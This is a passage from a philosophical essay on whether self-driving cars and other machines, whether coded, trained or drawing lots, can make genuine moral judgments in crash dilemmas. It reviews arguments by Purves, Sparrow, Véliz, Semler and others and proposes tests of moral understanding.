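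The method compares each proposed policy with the countries' choices in 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas. A country counts as approving a policy if the policy's choices match its own in more than half of the dilemmas about which it has a strong opinion. That is a low standard for consent, because a policy that chose at random would match about half the time. The weights also come from forced choices, so a country has no way to vote for a lottery or for ignoring age.

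In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a more cautious use of surveys, in which policymakers start with public attitudes and then test them against ethical theories and principles. Saving the larger group does fairly well on this test, since most people support it in nearly every survey and many moral theories at least permit it. The preference for high-status people clearly fails. The preference for the young is harder to settle, because it is strong and has some serious philosophical support but conflicts with the German ban on distinguishing people by age.

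Surveys are useful even to a government that rejects a popular preference. Awad and colleagues warn that if the law gives children no special protection, officials will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. Officials could start explaining before the crash, for instance in a public consultation. They would also need to describe the harms more plainly than most surveys have, including the extra deaths that an equal lottery would cause in the two-against-one case.

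## Whether rules, learning or chance amount to genuine moral judgment

A car that swerves in the two-against-one case does what most people in surveys want, but so would a car whose steering happened to jam at the right moment, and nobody would credit that car with a moral judgment. To make a moral judgment, a car would have to understand the reasons for swerving and act on them. Several philosophers argue that no machine can do this, however well it behaves.

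### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues, who made the anti-codifiability argument, have another argument that would apply even to a machine whose decisions were always correct:

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons, as well as do the right thing.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. There is therefore something wrong with leaving such decisions to a machine, however good they are.

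The first premise comes from just war theory, which requires a government to have a just cause for war and to fight because of that cause. Purves and colleagues hold soldiers to the same standard in everything they do on the battlefield. Reasons matter in ordinary life too. Giving Mary flowers is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous.

The second premise relies on theories of what it is to act for a reason. According to one, a belief and a desire together cause the act, as when a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. According to another, the agent takes some fact to count in favour of the act, which requires an attitude much like a belief. Purves and colleagues think that computers have no such mental states. If they are right, a car that swerves because two people are ahead is not acting for a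 reason, any more than a kettle is when it switches off because the water is boiling.

The main example Purves and colleagues give is a sociopathic soldier. He is not a sadist, but he never treats the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills scores of enemy soldiers, always within the rules that protect civilians and limit force, and he is good at it because their suffering does not move him. Purves and colleagues think that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by autonomous weapons. They accept that armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but think a policy of deploying large numbers of them is importantly different.

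The example is less clear than it looks, because part of our unease is surely about what the soldier would do under different orders, even though the story says he keeps the rules. He also has a serious fault, since a human being ought to care about suffering, but a machine is not obviously at fault for lacking a concern that nobody expects it to have.

The argument also has an odd result. Purves and colleagues say that it applies to an intelligent landmine that spares civilians but not to an ordinary one, which doesn't select its victims, though they add that the civilians' safety may matter more than this objection. The argument likewise counts against a car that detects pedestrians and swerves towards the smaller group, but not against a car with no crash program that runs over both people. An objection that applies only to the car that kills fewer people should have little influence on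 which car to build.

Purves and colleagues are more lenient towards driverless cars than towards autonomous weapons, for two reasons. People build driverless cars to make travel safer, not to kill. These cars will also hardly ever have to decide who dies, while an autonomous weapon would do so continually. But Purves and colleagues admit that this distinction may fail, and that perhaps no machine should make such decisions.

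Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that enemy combatants are legitimate targets in a just war, so a fair comparison would count only accidental killings of civilians. On that measure, the gap between cars and weapons is much smaller. This reply leaves out part of the argument, since Purves and colleagues want soldiers to have the right reasons even when they kill legitimate targets. But their two grounds for leniency towards driverless cars are weak for another reason, which is that both are reasons for allowing the cars on the road. Once the brakes have failed, neither the car's peaceful purpose nor the rarity of such crashes gives it a moral reason for swerving, so it is in the same position as the soldier.

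A better reply is that someone other than the machine can have the right reasons. Dombrovszki suggests that it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. Armies want machines without a moral sense because such machines follow directions precisely. Similarly, if legislators require cars to swerve because they want to save lives, they have acted for the right reason. This is a good answer to the objection to using the car, but anyone who gives it concedes that the car itself is not judging.

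### Adam and the app

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) begins with a machine that gives moral advice. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who taught that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but he often put his own family first.

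Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that can predict what a panel of experts would advise. Adam does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow thinks that Adam is being foolish and shallow. Nobody would call Brian shallow for using an app to work out what a mortgage will cost, or Charles for letting an engineer decide how to repair his car. If the advice turns out to be wrong, they can say that they made a sensible choice with the information they had. Adam cannot console himself this way, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision.

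Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Any competent person could do Brian's calculation for him, but nobody else can make Adam's decision. On this view, Adam's character and history affect what the choice involves for him, and he remains responsible for it whatever advice he takes. This doesn't make ethics a matter of opinion, since Adam cannot make his choice right by approving of it.

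The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such experience, and no face or body that could show whether it is sincere. Sparrow therefore thinks that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and that its advice is worth no more than a book's. A machine also could not face a dilemma of its own, because we cannot make sense of guilt ruining its life or forgiveness transforming it.

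A simpler explanation of what Adam did wrong is that he followed the app's answer without understanding the reasons for it. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is right from understanding why it is right. Adam may know the right answer, but he could not explain it to his father's friends. He would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned a panel of human ethicists and obeyed them without asking for their reasons. The example shows that Adam should have thought harder, but not whether the app had judged well.

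Sparrow's point about faces and bodies is also doubtful, since a reader can recognise wisdom in a letter from someone she has never seen. However, many readers would feel differently about a letter of condolence if they learned that a machine had written it, which suggests that it does matter whether the writer has lived a life. But this matters more for comfort and for advice about living with a loss than for noticing that a plan would get someone killed.

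The claim that dilemmas are personal also fits crash policy badly. Adam is deciding about his father, while a regulator who sets rules for how cars should crash is deciding for thousands of strangers. Those strangers could reasonably complain if the policy depended on the regulator's life history. They are entitled to a decision that another official could have reached and defended on the same grounds.

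The philosopher Don Howard would object that Sparrow is settling in advance a question that only research can answer. In *Can Machines Become Moral?*, published in Big Questions Online, Howard recalls that Auguste Comte declared in the 1830s that science could never discover what the sun is made of, just as other scientists were developing the method that revealed it. This is a fair warning about predictions of what machines will be able to do, but it is less effective against Sparrow, whose claim is about when it makes sense to attribute remorse to something. Sparrow says that if a machine lived alongside us and expressed itself so convincingly that we could attribute remorse to it, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. The claim is therefore nearly impossible to refute, because a successful counterexample might no longer count as a machine.

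### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films and feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms resemble zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can be a moral agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

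1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself and answer for what it does.
2. Both abilities require it to respond to moral reasons.
3. To respond to a moral reason, an agent has to care about it, and a being that feels nothing cannot care about anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

Véliz considers eight meanings of "autonomy" distinguished by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Most are irrelevant to whether something is a moral agent. For instance, engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without human help, but a tornado also does that and is not a moral agent. Only self-government and responsiveness to reasons seem to matter, and Véliz thinks that a machine has neither. A robot may offer to carry a woman's shopping when it detects that she is struggling, but it is following an instruction. Her aching arms are not a reason for the robot to help, because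 it has no desire to help and no idea what an ache is.

A machine also can't question its purpose. Some American for-profit colleges sell expensive, nearly worthless degrees, and algorithms find them customers by looking for poor people who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. A person doing that job could realize it was wrong and resign. Véliz says an algorithm can't do this, just as a killer robot can't become a pacifist.

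If this is right, a machine could not identify moral problems and respond well to them without being able to feel, so any explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense would also be a full ethical agent.

Some of these examples describe the limits of particular programs. Véliz writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. But a current language model will often change its answer when a user gives it a good argument, and will sometimes refuse a task as unethical. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input. But an argument spoken to a person is also an input, so we still need to know what makes the person's response different. The answer has to be feeling, so Véliz's whole argument depends on its third premise.

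Véliz supports that premise with the example of a woman who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it is responding to the reason she gave. People may flinch at the thought of hurting someone as they remember their own pain, and may smile when they imagine making a friend happy. Like the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, Véliz holds that beliefs alone never move us to act morally, so a being without feelings would have no moral motivation.

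Véliz also has a practical worry that the people responsible for an algorithm will escape blame if we treat it as a moral agent. Punishing a robot would be only for show, since it does not value the freedom it would lose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots that have to tell combatants from non-combatants will sometimes make mistakes, and so should be able to interpret blame and respond to it properly. A robot that did so might make fewer mistakes, but its designers would be no less responsible. Employers often have to answer for what their employees do, even though employees are moral agents. The danger of misplaced blame is a reason to write clear liability laws, but it is not evidence about what a machine can understand.

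### Moral agency without feeling

Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) gives the most direct answer to the claim that moral agents must have feelings. It concerns phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, such as pain. Semler defines a moral agent as one that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, and asks whether each capacity such an agent needs depends on phenomenal consciousness.

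On the standard theory of action, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, and none of these states has to feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but that belief does not feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker pen without feeling any longing. If a machine had states that caused its behaviour in the same way, it could act intentionally, which contradicts Purves and colleagues' second premise.

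Moral agents also need moral concepts, and the concept of pain is the hardest case. Semler concedes that a being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. But such a being could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people behave. We rely on this kind of knowledge when we think about other people's pain.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compared a machine without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of everything she touches. In Rodogno's view, she could not grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler answers that she could learn that blue calms people and work out that red suggests anger because of its association with blood and fire.

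Responsiveness to reasons has three parts. Suppose Aleks could take a short cut home but would injure someone on the way. He has to notice the person, treat the injury as a reason against the short cut, and change his route for that reason. Feelings help us do this, but they also mislead us, and we sometimes act on reasons we do not feel. Semler thinks a machine could get the information that feelings provide in other ways, such as by recognising signs of pain.

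Semler uses Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, reach the conclusion from the reasons and do the same in a similar case. An agent that understood why a car should swerve to spare two people would also see that it should not swerve into a person to spare two shop mannequins. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. We also understand much that we have not experienced. People who have never been refugees can understand that being a refugee matters morally, and people know that making an octopus suffer is wrong even though they don't know what its suffering is like.

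Véliz had already answered examples of this kind by arguing that some experience of pleasure and pain is enough. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with someone in labour because she has felt other pains, and refugees' neighbours and friends of octopuses have also felt pleasure and pain. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. But Semler asks why a small amount of experience should make so much difference when knowing that pain is bad supposedly makes none.

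Psychopathy seems to support Véliz's view, since many psychopaths are intelligent but unmoved by other people's suffering. Semler points out that they may understand morality and ignore it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents. They also have problems with rational self-control, so their behaviour doesn't show what a lack of feeling does by itself.

Semler notes that most philosophers reject the view that people do everything for their own pleasure. If someone can help a stranger because it is right, whether or not it will feel good, a machine might do so too. It could want people to be well off without getting any satisfaction from it.

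The argument is weak at its first step. The woman with the passport is conscious and could bring her belief about Switzerland to mind. John Searle argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. If that is true, states that only function as beliefs in a machine are not beliefs, and Semler's machine does not act for a reason. Searle's view is controversial, and the popular theories of belief that Semler reviews do not include this condition.

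Semler makes the stronger case on whether feeling is necessary, because the critics have not explained what feeling adds that information and a suitable aim could not. This does not make any existing machine a moral agent. Semler excludes cash machines and simple chatbots, and expects the necessary capacities to be hard to build. Someone could also accept the whole argument and still want conscious beings to decide who dies, but they would have to explain why consciousness matters for that decision.

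### A lower threshold for moral agency

A quicker way to count machines as moral agents is to ask for less. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a "mind-less morality" that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. They count something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- *Interactivity*: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
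- *Autonomy*: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a machine meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Animals and organisations can also be moral agents on this account.

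The choice of features can reverse the verdict. Suppose we observe only deaths and set the threshold at the fewest possible. A car that always swerves in the two-against-one case is then good. Over ten such crashes, a car that draws lots with equal odds would have only about a one in a thousand chance of staying within the threshold every time, so it would almost certainly turn out evil. If we instead observe the odds the car gives each pedestrian and set the threshold at equal odds, the lottery car is good and the car that always swerves is evil.

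This approach is useful to inspectors, who need measurable standards and don't want to settle what a mind is. It has much in common with functional morality, but it cannot identify genuine moral judgment, because a car that hits whatever weighs least can pass a test that counts deaths as easily as one that cares about people. Véliz objects that nothing can be a moral agent unless we can hold it responsible. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they are using the term more broadly, but then calling a machine a moral agent doesn't answer the critics' question.

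### Would randomness make a machine free?

A machine that always follows its program seems to lack free will, which many people consider necessary for moral agency. A random element would at least allow the same car to act differently in the same situation.

In 1950 Alan Turing described a computer "with a random element", whose instructions might include throwing a die. He wrote that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". In a radio talk the next year, he suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that neither was necessary, because pseudo-random choices, based for example on the digits of π, would do.

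Proudfoot examines these remarks and explains why a roulette wheel does not make a machine free. Most accounts of free will require that the agent could have acted differently, or that the agent is the ultimate source of the act. A machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently, but only because the ball could have landed somewhere else. The ultimate source of its behaviour is the spin of the wheel rather than any choice by the machine.

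This is a version of the luck objection to free will, which applies to people as well. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines God returning the universe a thousand times to the moment before someone decides whether to tell the truth. If the decision is undetermined, she might tell the truth in about half the replays and lie in the rest. She is the same in every replay until she decides, so nothing about her explains the difference, and it looks like a matter of chance.

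Robert Kane, who thinks free will requires undetermined choices, has a good reply. He describes a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault and is torn between stopping to help and going on. Even if her choice is undetermined, she has her own reasons for both options and is trying to do both. Whichever she does, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do for a reason.

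This reply does not support the claim that a car that draws lots is a moral agent, because the car has no reason of its own for sparing either the pair or the person at the side, and it is not torn between them. If it is a moral agent, something other than the draw makes it one. Replacing its pseudo-random generator with radioactive material would make its choice undetermined, but it would be absurd to say that this gave the car a conscience.

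Many philosophers are compatibilists, who believe that an act can be free even if earlier events determined it, provided that it comes from the agent's own reasons in the right way. On their view, a deterministic machine does not need randomness to be free, whereas on Kane's view it needs randomness and much more. Under either view, adding a random number generator to a car that cannot respond to reasons will not make the car free.

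Chance can still be useful to an agent that does respond to reasons. Turing pointed out that random search is sometimes a good way to solve a problem. A car's planner could generate thousands of possible paths at random, then choose one by comparing the harm each would do. Chance would affect which paths the planner considered, but would not decide among them.

Proudfoot argues that Turing had a different view, that free will depends partly on how we respond to an agent. Turing thought the same about intelligence, which we stop attributing to a machine once we discover its rules. On this view, the lottery car might seem free to a bystander but not to the engineer who installed the generator. This may describe well how people use the word "free", but it is a poor guide to moral judgment, because a manufacturer could make a car seem more like a moral judge just by hiding how it works.

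### Three cars in the same crash

Suppose three empty cars each face the two-against-one case. Engineers have programmed the first with a theory that requires minimising deaths. The second runs on a neural network trained on thousands of simulated crashes in which people had marked the better manoeuvre. The third draws lots with equal odds. The first two swerve, and the third swerves half the time.

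| Capacity | Coded theory | Learned from examples | Draws lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | Only if simple working states count as beliefs and desires | The same, with a stronger case if it can form plans and revise them | The same for driving, but it does not choose the result of the draw |
| Moral concepts | Very limited | Possible | None needed |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Only to numbers of deaths | Possible, depending on what it learned | None in choosing whom to hit |
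| Moral understanding | No | Possible if it can also explain and generalise | No |
| Feelings, or a life in which the decision matters | No good evidence | No good evidence | No good evidence |

The coded car responds to a morally relevant fact, because it would stay on course if there were one person ahead and two at the side. But its programmers decided that deaths matter, and the car cannot question this. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against naming parts of a program after the mental abilities they hoped it had. If the car's program contains a quantity called "deaths", an engineer could rename it "crates" and the car would drive the same way.

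A good test of whether an agent has a concept is whether it can use that concept in new combinations. Semler notes that someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. A car with the concept of death should be able to apply it outside collisions, for example by not blocking an ambulance. If the car counts only the people in its path, it has a useful measurement rather than a concept. Programs that reason in logic, such as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's, do better because they can apply the same conditions to many situations, but people still specify which effects are bad.

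The car that learned from examples is harder to assess, since nobody wrote down what it responds to. It may have learned to protect people, or only to steer away from large shapes. An inspector could replace the two pedestrians with two mannequins, or with one person pushing a large trolley, and see whether the car still swerves. The inspector could also look for activity inside the network that represents the number of people ahead, and change it to represent one person instead of two. If the car then stops swerving, the number of people probably helps cause the swerve.

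This would show that the network responds to one moral reason, as the coded car also does. Driving alone would not show that it understands that reason. A system that included a language model might provide evidence of understanding by explaining why it had swerved, following someone else's explanation and applying the same reason to a case with an ambulance. Language models can already produce such explanations, but an explanation counts as evidence only if it matches what actually caused the swerve.

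The most impressive evidence of moral judgment would be a system that found mistakes in its own training. Suppose the people who labelled its training examples had favoured executives over homeless people. A system that only copied them would do the same. A system that noticed the pattern, objected that a person's job has no bearing on their claim to survive, and drove accordingly would be doing something like assessing its own objective, which Véliz says no algorithm can do. Even if it had learned the objection from other texts, as a sceptic could argue, that alone would not show that it lacked judgment, because children also learn most of their moral objections from other people.

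No test of this kind would reveal whether the car feels anything, because a model trained on human writing can produce expressions of remorse whether or not it feels any. Someone who agrees with Véliz or Sparrow would therefore deny that the car had made a moral judgment, even if it passed every test above, while someone who agrees with Semler could accept that it had, if the tests were varied enough and its explanations proved accurate.

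The lottery car is the easiest to assess. In a thousand runs of the two-against-one case, it should swerve about 500 times. With five people on the crossing, it should still swerve about 500 times, because the number of people doesn't affect the draw. A car with a weighted lottery would swerve about 667 times with two people on the crossing and about 833 times with five. Chance still settles each crash, but the odds depend on the number of people, so in this respect a weighted lottery is closer to the coded theory than to an equal lottery.

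### Drawing lots after judging

Two doctors each have one donor kidney and two patients who need it. The first doctor reads both files and talks to the patients before tossing a coin. The second tosses a coin without opening the files. The patients have the same chances in both cases, but only the first doctor has made a moral judgment. She judged that neither patient had a stronger claim and that a fair chance was the right response, and she used the coin to make the choice that her judgment had left open.

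The car described above resembles the doctor who did not read the files. Its designers may have judged that everyone at risk has an equal claim, in which case the lottery carries out their judgment. But if they installed it to avoid thinking about the problem, nobody has made a judgment. The car would behave the same way in both cases, so an inspector would have to look at the designers' records or ask them for their reasons.

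A machine could in principle be like the doctor who read the files. It would have to compare the pedestrians' claims itself, conclude that they were equal and choose a lottery for that reason. To test this, an inspector could add a difference that should matter to the one-against-one case, such as one pedestrian having cut the car's brake lines. A machine that drew lots because it judged the claims equal should now reconsider, while one that always draws lots would still do so. The inspector should also try differences that don't matter, such as the colour of someone's coat, which should leave the machine still willing to draw lots.

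Many actual designs would fall somewhere between the two. A car that draws lots only when the numbers of people are equal compares the options only by number. It ignores every other reason for abandoning the lottery, so it would treat the saboteur and the innocent pedestrian alike.

The luck objection does not count against an agent that chooses a lottery after judging. Chance determines the result, but the agent chose to use a lottery and can give its reasons for doing so.

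This distinction is a problem for Grinbaum, who wants machines to draw lots so that they don't make moral judgments. If a machine worked out for itself that two people had equal claims, and drew lots for that reason, it would already have made a moral judgment.
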